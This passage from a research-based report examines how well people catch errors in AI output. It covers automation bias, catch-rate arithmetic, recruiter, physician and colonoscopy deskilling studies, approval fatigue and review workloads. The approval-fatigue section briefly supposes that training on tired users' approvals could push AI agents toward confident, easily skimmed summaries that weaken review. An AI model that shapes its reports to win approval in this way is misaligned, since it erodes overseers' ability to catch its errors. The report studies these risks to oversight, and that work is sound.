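|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Catch rate | 85% | 44% | 85% |
| Escaped errors | 76 | 28 | 8 |
| False alarms | 1,570 | 160 | 1,640 |
| Total cost (one false alarm = 1) | 3,100 | 700 | 1,800 |

The number of errors that reviewers miss still falls from about 76 to 28, because errors became ten times rarer while the miss rate rose less than fourfold. But an evaluator who assumed that reviewers would keep catching 85 percent of errors would have forecast only 8 missed errors.

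Improving the system does not always reduce escaped errors, even with an ideal reviewer. When half of all items are faulty, the same reviewer is suspicious enough to flag more than two-thirds of the sound items, and only about 31 errors in 10,000 items escape. If the system improves until 10 percent of items are faulty, the best threshold for flagging an item rises, and about 81 errors in 10,000 items escape.

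Real searchers may depart from this ideal. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that the low-prevalence effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last response, which suggests that some misses came from answering "no" too quickly. But *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that the effect was robust in later experiments closer to baggage screening. Searchers seemed to have changed their threshold for reporting a target, and their sensitivity had not fallen.

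### When less monitoring is reasonable

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, argue that missing a failure does not prove a person was complacent. Someone with several things to watch should look least often at whatever seldom goes wrong, so even a person who monitors perfectly would miss some failures. To demonstrate complacency, researchers must show that the person monitored less than they should have.

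The worked example supports this objection. A manager who saw the catch rate fall from 85 to 44 percent might blame the reviewers, although they had responded correctly to a better system. If they had kept the old threshold, they would have caught about 20 more faults but raised roughly 1,480 more false alarms, or about 73 for each extra fault. The example treats a miss as only 20 times as bad as a false alarm. It would have to be about 210 times as bad to make an 85 percent catch rate worthwhile again.

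The first of Parasuraman and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with a sensible division of attention, because how closely people monitor a routine should depend on how often it fails, and one that consistently misses 44 percent of malfunctions deserves close watching. Their finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do fits better. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students who looked at the gauges less did not steer measurably better, although one would expect the attention they saved to help, and they found the task just as difficult as the unaided students did.

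The argument also assumes that reviewers know the error rate. Suppose the reviewer in the example estimates it from the faults they catch. At a catch rate of 44 percent, they find 22 faults in 10,000 items and conclude that 0.22 percent are faulty, when the true share is 0.5 percent. If they then adopted the best threshold for 0.22 percent, their catch rate would fall to about 29 percent, and their next estimate would be lower still. Each adjustment is reasonable given what the reviewer has seen, but the reviewer ends up checking too little.

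The people who review are often not the people harmed by errors. An engineer who delays a release faces complaints the same day, while a customer or the accounts department bears most of the harm from a missed fault. If a miss is only 5 times as bad for the engineer as a false alarm, the catch rate that best serves the engineer is about 20 percent, and 40 of the 50 errors escape. Reduced monitoring can therefore be rational for the reviewer and still be a poor safeguard. An evaluator who relies on the review needs to know the catch rate, whether or not anyone is to blame for it.

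When a reviewer starts catching fewer faults, measuring false alarms as well as misses helps to find the cause. Together the two rates determine *d*′, which measures how well the reviewer distinguishes faulty items from sound ones. If *d*′ has not changed, the reviewer has raised their threshold for flagging an item, and asking for more effort is unlikely to help much. If *d*′ has fallen, the reviewer may be reading less of each item.

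### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* applies similar reasoning to AI advice. In its mathematical model, a recruiter uses a machine's advice to calculate the probability that a candidate is good. The recruiter can then accept the more likely answer or make an effort that always reveals the truth but reduces the recruiter's payoff by *C*. Effort is worthwhile only if the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, because otherwise the risk of error is smaller than *C*. The recruiter is always right with a useless machine, because they always make the effort, and with a perfect machine, which makes effort unnecessary. With a machine between these extremes, the recruiter sometimes accepts wrong advice, so a better machine can lead to worse decisions.

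To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the candidates' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known. Recruiters worked without AI or with a system that was right about 75 percent, 85 percent or nearly 100 percent of the time, and were told which. The main results cover the last 32 applications, which followed a practice period with feedback.

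| AI system | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Nearly perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75 percent system spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those without AI, while those with the 85 percent system spent no extra time. That difference is statistically clear, but the one-point difference in correct decisions between these two groups could easily be chance. The group with the weaker system did better on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, by a margin at the edge of statistical significance.

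Dell'Acqua doesn't report how often recruiters caught the systems' errors, but the averages in the table imply approximate rates. Recruiters overrode nearly all of the weaker system's wrong recommendations but only about half of the better system's. Although the better system made fewer errors, recruiters using it accepted a wrong recommendation in about 7 of every 100 decisions, compared with 1 or 2 in 100 for recruiters using the weaker system. Recruiters using the weaker system lost most of this advantage because they also overrode about 31 percent of its correct recommendations, compared with about 22 percent for the better system.

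Popular accounts have overstated the result. Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions in the experiment than those with no AI, but a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, has them making worse ones. Collins also points out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. For example, they described the better system as having performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", which could have affected how hard the recruiters worked.

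Collins's main criticism is that the 85 percent accurate system would have done better without recruiters, who were right only 74 percent of the time when using it. Even with the nearly perfect system, recruiters overrode enough correct advice to lower accuracy to 85 percent. The model assumes that human effort always finds the truth, but recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Removing the human check would have improved decisions on this narrow task, which had a known right answer. A company could justify keeping the check only if recruiters caught something the accuracy score left out, such as a forged qualification.

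### Physicians given wrong advice

Experiments in medicine more often test what happens when the advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. This group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with error-free advice.

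The training evidently did not fully protect the physicians. But the trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice. The error rate was also artificially high, at half of the cases. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 points. With errors in only 5 percent of cases, the same fall would lower the average score by little more than one point. But physicians who saw errors that rarely might trust the advice more and so miss a larger share of its errors.

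*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical AI research, treats evidence of this kind as a warning that still needs confirmation, because it comes from single studies or weak designs. In one such study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group rated about 20 percent correctly and the most experienced about 46 percent. These figures also compare correct advice with wrong advice, without a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Correct AI advice helped the participants, while wrong advice reduced their accuracy significantly below that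 baseline.

More training in the task itself may reduce the risk. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small randomised simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training were much less susceptible to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The residents judged written descriptions of breast scans, not actual images. Experience can also reduce the benefit of a reliable system. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the more experienced recruiters gained more from the weaker system but less from the nearly perfect one, because they were more willing to override both.

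People who show automation bias can also ignore good advice. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent. An AI system that sometimes misleads its users can still improve their results overall, as the aid in the flight simulator did. In a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists.

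### Approval fatigue

A user whose AI agent stops to ask permission is in much the same position as the multitasking participants in the flight simulator. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. The user has to judge each step as an expert would, remember what the agent has already done and anticipate what might go wrong, on top of their own work.

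Their article is a position paper and presents no new experiment. Its evidence for the effect on users of AI agents comes partly from people's own accounts, such as those of developers who find the work stultifying. Approval records are also hard to interpret. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve the great majority of its requests, but attentive users of a good agent would do the same. To show fatigue, a researcher would have to find that users approve a larger share of the *bad* requests as a session goes on.

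Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. This second argument is weaker, because some changes could make oversight easier, for example if an agent asked less often and only about consequential actions.

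Mitchell and colleagues also raise the risk, which they do not measure, that user fatigue could make the agent itself worse. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train a system further. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make later reviews less careful.

### What countermeasures achieved

Telling people to be careful has had little effect. In a second experiment, Skitka's team divided 144 students into one-person and two-person crews and tried several remedies on the same flight task. Students told only that they *could* verify the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of the 6 wrong ones on average. Those told that they *must* verify followed 3.31, which was not a statistically reliable improvement. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction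 made a measurable difference.

Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed to 2.59. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias is correct if "prevent" means "eliminate", but this training removed about a third of the commission errors. It did not reduce omission errors, possibly because people have no cue to start checking when the aid gives no alert.

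People may learn more from experiencing a system's failures than from being told about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automatic alarm and diagnosis system. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while the others were only told that failures might occur. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports a closely related experiment, also with 24 people, that used wrong diagnoses instead. Participants who had experienced a wrong diagnosis in training later checked significantly more of the information needed to verify the system's advice, though often still not all of it.

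Wolfe and colleagues had a similar success with rare targets. Several attempts to get searchers to adopt a lower threshold for reporting a target failed, but brief retraining worked. During the retraining, targets were common and searchers learned immediately whether each answer was right. They kept the lower threshold when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. Companies that use seeded errors to measure reviewers might get some of this benefit too, if they promptly tell reviewers what they missed. The lower threshold would also bring more false alarms, which someone has to investigate.

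Another approach, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the AI's advice, so that the advice doesn't anchor their opinion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design with about 200 people, along with two others that made participants wait for the advice or ask for it. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation with the advice did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that chooses tools by user satisfaction might well reject them.

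Committing first can also make people too attached to their own answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had veterinary radiologists record a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing an AI system's findings. These radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Doing so did not lengthen the task. Committing first probably helps most when the reviewer is good at the task alone, and could do harm when the AI is much better, as it was in the recruiter experiment.

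Neither experiment involved an agent that produces long pieces of work. Writing the whole refund change before looking at the agent's version would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but an engineer could first list the cases the change must handle. An engineer who had listed vouchers would have had a reason to run the one test that nobody ran.

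## Whether AI use weakens the skills that checking requires

An engineer listing the cases that a refund change must handle has to know that vouchers are one of them. Engineers who no longer write refund code may not know this, so the catch rate could fall even if reviewers are as careful as ever.

Experienced people may lose skills (deskilling), and newcomers may never acquire them. Researchers usually look for both by measuring *unaided performance*, which is how well a person does the task without the AI system. But doing a task and checking it take different skills. How easily an engineer writes refund code may not show whether they would notice that someone else's change mishandles vouchers. Unaided performance is therefore only indirect evidence about the catch rate.

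### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) uses a camera to search the large bowel for growths called polyps, especially *adenomas*, which can develop into cancer. Endoscopists are commonly measured by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. An AI detection system analyses the same video and marks anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist still has to find the polyps it misses, so in colonoscopy, checking the system is close to searching without help.

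Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had almost 28 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

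Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), suggests this extra workload might explain the result. Endoscopists are likely to find less when they hurry, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study does not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

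The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Their median age was 59, compared with 62 before, and adenomas are much more common after 60. However, more of them were men, who tend to have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the estimate hardly changed. But they did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of patients, so they could not adjust for everything that might matter.

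The results from the days with AI raise the same doubt. With the system on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before they had any AI. If lost skill explains the whole fall in unaided detection, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, the system made up for only about half of it. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the system may have helped in the usual way. An earlier randomised trial of the same system found a relative gain of about 20 percent, compared with about 13 percent here.

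Even if AI use caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time cannot explain much of the fall, because such experienced doctors' skills would hardly change over a short period. The same reasoning counts against rapid deskilling. They suggest instead that people who get used to the system become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That sounds more like complacency than lost skill, and it might disappear faster.

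It is also unclear how much the fall matters to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy was 0.062 before and 0.063 after. Advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate change.

### Studies in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced endoscopists, this share was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterward. For the seven less experienced ones, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, it was 31.9 percent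 before AI, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent afterward.

The final rate did not differ significantly from the first in either group. The less experienced endoscopists appeared to keep part of their gain mostly because those with low detection rates performed few colonoscopies in the last phase. When the team adjusted for differences between endoscopists, almost no gain remained. So AI helped this group while it was on, with no clear sign that it left them better or worse at working without it.

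In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years, 53 endoscopists performed colonoscopies both with and without it. The team kept a running total of how far detection differed from an expected rate, which shows trends that a single average would hide. In procedures without AI, detection improved among endoscopists whose rate had been at least 25 percent before the hospital introduced the system, but did not change significantly among the others.

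| | Budzyń and colleagues (Poland) | Pedersen and colleagues (Norway) | Okumura and colleagues (Japan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | 53, no novices |
| Colonoscopies compared | 1,443 | 5,013 | 4,712 |
| Outcome | Adenomas of any size | Polyps of 5 mm or more | Adenomas |
| Unaided work measured | Between days with AI | After AI was removed | Alongside work with AI |
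| Change in unaided detection | Down 6.0 points | No significant change | Maintained or improved |

### What the disagreement permits one to conclude

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. Their endoscopists had stopped using AI, while the Polish ones still used it on other days, so the effect might be strong during use and fade afterwards. The Japanese study counts against this explanation, because its endoscopists were also still using AI and their unaided detection did not fall.

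The results may also differ because the studies used different outcome measures. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so if AI makes endoscopists worse only at spotting very small growths, only the Polish measure would fall. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation. To test it, researchers would have to apply both measures to the same colonoscopies.

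The Norwegian endoscopists may also have relied on AI less, which would make them less likely to lose their skills. The experienced ones found no more polyps with the system than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some were averse to using it.

The Norwegian study also included patients with inflammatory bowel disease, whom the other two studies excluded. Endoscopists found far fewer polyps in these patients, who made up 26 percent of the less experienced group's patients in the first phase but only 15 percent in the last. This change could have hidden a decline, because the study's estimate of the change between these phases does not adjust for differences between patients. Three of the seven endoscopists in this group also performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

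The Norwegian figures for experienced endoscopists are firmer, but they don't rule out some deskilling. The odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (below 1 means detection fell), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. With a starting detection rate of 28.3 percent, that interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, so the two intervals overlap. If both studies had measured the same thing and the true effect were identical, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

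The Japanese result is reassuring but also has weaknesses. Endoscopists could improve over three years for ordinary reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomes the findings but notes that they come from one hospital and that the team included developers of the system.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that endoscopists in the Japanese data found 31 invasive cancers in the procedures without AI and 16 in an equal number with it. They suggest that the system may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's team answers that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, so AI would hardly have affected whether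 anyone saw them. Okumura's team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in some way nobody measured. If so, the comparison of detection rates is also less reliable.

The evidence suggests that experienced endoscopists who use AI for some months are unlikely to suffer a large and lasting loss of skill. They could still suffer a smaller loss, or a lapse that lasts only while they are using the system. Replying to letters about its study, the Polish team called the work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. None of the three studies measured the catch rate, which is the share of polyps missed by AI that the endoscopist then found.

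### Control groups that had already used AI

Budzyń and colleagues point out that their result, if real, would also change how to read earlier trials of AI in colonoscopy. These trials compared detection with and without AI, and treated detection without AI as normal care. But if the endoscopists in the control group had been using AI on other patients, they may have been performing below their usual standard.

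Suppose endoscopists detect adenomas in a share *u* of patients before they have ever used AI, and in a share *a* when they use it. If exposure to AI lowers their unaided detection by *d*, a trial that starts after the exposure measures a benefit of

*a* − (*u* − *d*) = (*a* − *u*) + *d*.

The benefit measured in the trial includes the harm *d*. In the second period of the Polish data, detection was 22.4 percent without AI and 25.3 percent with it, a gain of 2.9 points. But detection with AI was still 3.1 points lower than in the period before AI was introduced.

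Endoscopists' earlier exposure to AI might matter a good deal when interpreting trials of it. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. But Zhou objects that nobody can say whether exposure inflated such results without looking at each trial's design, particularly whether the endoscopists in the control group had used AI.

A trial avoids the problem if its control group works at sites without the system. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports such a trial in the US health service for veterans. Randomly selected hospitals received AI devices, and the others served as controls. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the 42 hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the 97 without it.

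The control hospitals had no devices, so the relative gain of about 4.9 points cannot have come from AI making the control group worse. AI therefore seems to improve detection. The gain is smaller than the 8 points in a review of 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, as one would expect if exposure to AI had inflated the gains in some of those trials. But the difference could also arise because the endoscopists treating the veterans started from a high detection rate and did not have to use the devices. Dominitz and colleagues did not test how well the endoscopists with AI could work without it, and they describe the risk of deskilling as undetermined.

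The trial can also understate the benefit. If using AI teaches people something, as it may have taught the better Japanese endoscopists, *d* is negative. The travel company would have the same problem if it gave its engineers an AI reviewing aid and compared their reviews with and without it six months later. To learn how the aid had changed their catch rate, the company would need to have measured that rate before anyone used the aid.

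### Accountants and cancer specialists

The colonoscopy studies cover months or a few years, but a case in accounting involves a much longer period of automation. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a company that stopped using software that had handled a routine accounting task for years. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the task was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. The accountants could no longer complete the task without the software, which caused major problems for clients.

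Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this *latent* deskilling, because the loss is not obvious while the system is running. Their later analysis, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), describes how it can build up. Workers and managers who rely on the software become complacent, and pay less attention to what it is doing, to keeping up their own competence and to assessing its output. As their skills fade, they have to rely on the software even more.

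Assessing the output is a checking skill, so this case study is more relevant to the catch rate than the colonoscopy results are. It also explains why a company might get no warning, since the people who would have to report the problem are losing the ability to see it. But it covers only one firm, and the researchers had no test of the accountants' skills from before the software arrived. A reviewer who only approves an agent's code is more like the accountants, who had stopped doing the task altogether, than the endoscopists, who still performed every colonoscopy themselves.

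Specialists sometimes report the same kind of loss while they are still using a system. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year studying how radiation oncology specialists used AI to plan cancer treatment. Their job includes reviewing the plans the AI produces. Early gains in efficiency hid what the team calls "intuition rust", a gradual dulling of expert judgement. Interviews can reveal such a worry before anyone has measured it, but people are poor judges of their own skills, and the study does not establish that the specialists missed more errors.

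### Learning with an AI assistant

People who learn a trade with AI may never acquire the skills needed to check its work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete coding tasks with a programming library they did not know. Some had an AI assistant. All then took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for the rest. They had finished the tasks only slightly faster, and that difference could have been due to chance.

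The gap was widest on questions about diagnosing errors in code. This makes the experiment the most relevant one here to checking, because a reviewer has to recognise that code is wrong and work out why. The engineers without AI probably did better on these questions because they had more practice. They ran into more errors and had to fix them, while those with the assistant avoided most of that work.

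Quiz scores also seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Engineers who had it write the code and moved on did badly. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked it only conceptual questions, did about as well as people without AI. But the engineers chose how to use it, so the difference may be due to the more curious ones learning more. They took the quiz immediately after a short task, so it cannot show what happens over a year of work. Nobody was asked to review an agent's code.

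Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two designs of AI assistant with nearly a thousand high-school students practising mathematics in Turkey. One group had an ordinary chatbot that would answer any question. Another had a tutor that used teachers' notes to give hints without giving the solution. A third group had only their books and notes.

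Both kinds of AI greatly improved the students' practice scores. In a later exam without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the students without AI, so the guidance removed the harm, but the large gain in practice did not carry over into the exam. A school that judged the tutor by practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much students had learned.

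The exam tested whether students could solve problems, not whether they could find mistakes in someone else's solution. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports randomised experiments with tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, in which people who had briefly used an AI assistant did worse once it was gone and were more likely to give up. The effect appeared within minutes, so it is probably not a loss of skill, but it may be a change in how much effort people are willing to make. That could still affect checking, because a reviewer who gives up early will not write the voucher test.

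These findings matter more for future reviewers than for today's. Bainbridge had the same worry about the successors of the first plant operators. A company that hires fewer beginners will also have fewer people learning these skills.

### When people did better after using AI

Training with AI does not always weaken people's skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with an AI detection system and three who had trained without one. The comparison covered the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each endoscopist performed without AI after training. The AI-trained endoscopists found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, and the others in 30.3 percent. The AI-trained group also found more sessile lesions (12.5 against 7.1 percent), which are flat polyps that are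 easy to overlook.

Although these percentages come from six thousand patients, the study compared only three endoscopists with three others, so one unusually careful endoscopist could account for much of the gap. The study was also retrospective, and the researchers did not randomly assign trainees to the two kinds of training.

The result is still plausible because the system marks a place on the screen and leaves the trainee to look, decide whether it is a polyp and remove it. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts may have taught the trainees to examine the bowel more thoroughly, and the trainees spent about a minute longer on the inspection. Each trainee also had to complete at least 500 colonoscopies under supervision. A coding assistant that writes the whole solution does the part of the work that would have taught the engineer something, and Shen and Tamkin's participants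 had no supervisor to make up for that.

An editorial on the veterans' study, reported by Calafiore (2026) in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, warns of the opposite effect. It says trainees could come to depend on AI, which could hide their lack of skill until the AI is removed. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists fit neither prediction well. Their detection rate barely changed between the first and final phases, which were nearly a year and a half apart on average, after the team adjusted for differences between endoscopists. AI may have held back the improvement expected from practice, or they may have already reached a plateau, as trainees in an earlier study did after about 300 colonoscopies. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group that never used AI.

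In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-service workers at a company that introduced an AI system to suggest replies. The system sometimes failed unexpectedly, and the workers had to answer customers without it. During these outages, those who had used it for longer still handled conversations faster than they had before the company introduced the system. They seem to have learned from its suggestions, which were based on the habits of the company's best performers.

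An outage is a fairly good natural test because workers cannot prepare for it or choose when it happens. But this one measured job performance, mainly speed. Someone who has absorbed the system's phrases may answer quickly without being any better at noticing when a suggestion is wrong. They may even be worse at it if they have also absorbed the system's mistakes, which now look normal to them.

### Whether people can check what they no longer do

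Some loss of unaided performance might not matter to a company that never intends to switch the system off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and other parts more. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame for polyps and more on exposing parts of the bowel that are hard to see. The letter compares this to the effects of calculators and autopilots, and argues that it becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

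Whether AI use weakens people's ability to check its output depends on which skills they lose. A person who cannot do long division quickly can still see that a calculator's answer is ten times too big, because estimating is a separate and easier skill. An endoscopist who stops scanning for polyps has no easier skill to rely on, because discovering that the system missed a polyp requires finding the polyp.

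Reviewing code lies somewhere in between. Forgetting the exact commands for issuing a refund would do the engineer little harm, but to catch the voucher error, the engineer must know that vouchers exist and how the billing system treats them. The catch rate may not change much if the agent takes over only the typing, but if it also works out what the code must do, the engineer loses practice at the skill the review depends on.

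When reviewers lose skill, their sensitivity (*d*′) falls, and they miss more faults and raise more false alarms. In the earlier signal-detection example, 5 percent of 10,000 items are faulty, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| | *d*′ = 2 | *d*′ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 85% | 78% |
| Escaped errors | 76 | 108 |
| False alarms | 1,570 | 2,250 |

These figures assume that reviewers know how good they are and adjust their threshold accordingly. The accountants did not know that they had lost their skills until the software was gone. A reviewer in that position might also approve too readily, because nothing they read looks wrong.

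Nobody has yet measured how the share of an AI system's errors that a group catches changes as the group's unaided skills decline. Shen and Tamkin come closest, but they tested error diagnosis with quiz questions about code, not by having people review the assistant's work. A company could switch its system off for a day to see what its staff can still do alone, but to see whether they can still check the system, it would have to leave it on and count the errors they catch.

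## How AI changes the amount of review and who does it

AI systems change how much work needs review and who has to review it. Even careful, skilled reviewers need time. The travel company's first agent made 1,000 code changes and its replacement made 4,000, but the engineers got no extra hours to read them.

### When output outgrows reviewing time

Suppose the company's engineers together spend 20 hours a week on review and take half an hour over each change, so they can review 40 changes a week. With an agent, the team starts producing 100 changes a week, which would take 50 hours to review in the same way. If the company doesn't find the other 30 hours, it can let changes wait, in which case the backlog grows by 60 a week and reaches 240 after four weeks, or six weeks of reviewing. Alternatively, the engineers can cut their review time to 12 minutes per change, or review 40 changes and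 let the other 60 through unread.

Whether fully reviewing some changes or briefly reviewing all of them lets through fewer errors depends on how much a reviewer finds in a short review. Suppose 5 of the 100 changes are faulty and a half-hour review catches 80 percent of faults. If the engineers pick 40 changes at random, they will review 2 of the 5 faulty ones on average and catch 1.6 faults. Reviewing all 100 changes for 12 minutes each catches more if a short review finds more than 32 percent of faults. It may well do so when the faults are easy to see, but not when an engineer needs the first ten minutes to work out what the code does. Full reviews also catch more if the engineers can tell which changes are risky. If the riskiest 40 contain 4 of the 5 faults, fully reviewing those 40 would catch 3.2 on average.

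Delays begin before the engineers reach their limit. If changes arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from submission to the end of review:

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*),

where *λ* is the number of changes that arrive per week and *μ* is the number the team can review. With *μ* at 40, the average is half a working day when 30 changes arrive each week, half a week when 38 arrive, and two weeks when 39.5 arrive. A team that is already close to its limit can therefore get into trouble when output rises by only 4 percent.

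A backlog is easy to notice because colleagues complain about changes that have not gone out, but nobody complains that a review took only 12 minutes. A manager who responds to complaints will tend to press for faster reviews, and the catch rate can fall without anyone deciding to lower it.

### More code from newcomers, more review for experts

Much of the evidence on who does the extra reviewing comes from open-source software. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project by submitting a *pull request*, and the project's experienced developers decide whether to accept it. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft. They compared activity before and after June 2021, when the code-hosting site GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggests code as a developer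 types. GitHub endorsed the preview for only five programming languages, so the researchers used projects in other languages as the comparison. They could not see which developers used Copilot.

Projects in the endorsed languages received 4.3 percent more pull requests and 17.7 percent more lines of code, so the average pull request probably got longer, which would make each one take longer to read. For a given number of pull requests, developers also made 2.4 percent more revisions after submitting their code. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the submitted code was worse, though reviewers who read the code more closely would also have asked for more revisions.

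The extra code came mainly from people who had contributed little before. Among 1,699 developers, the least active quarter made 43.5 percent more *commits* (saved sets of changes). The most active quarter, whom the team calls core contributors, made 19 percent fewer commits and reviewed 6.5 percent more pull requests. The average core contributor's reviews rose by about 10 a year, from 166.

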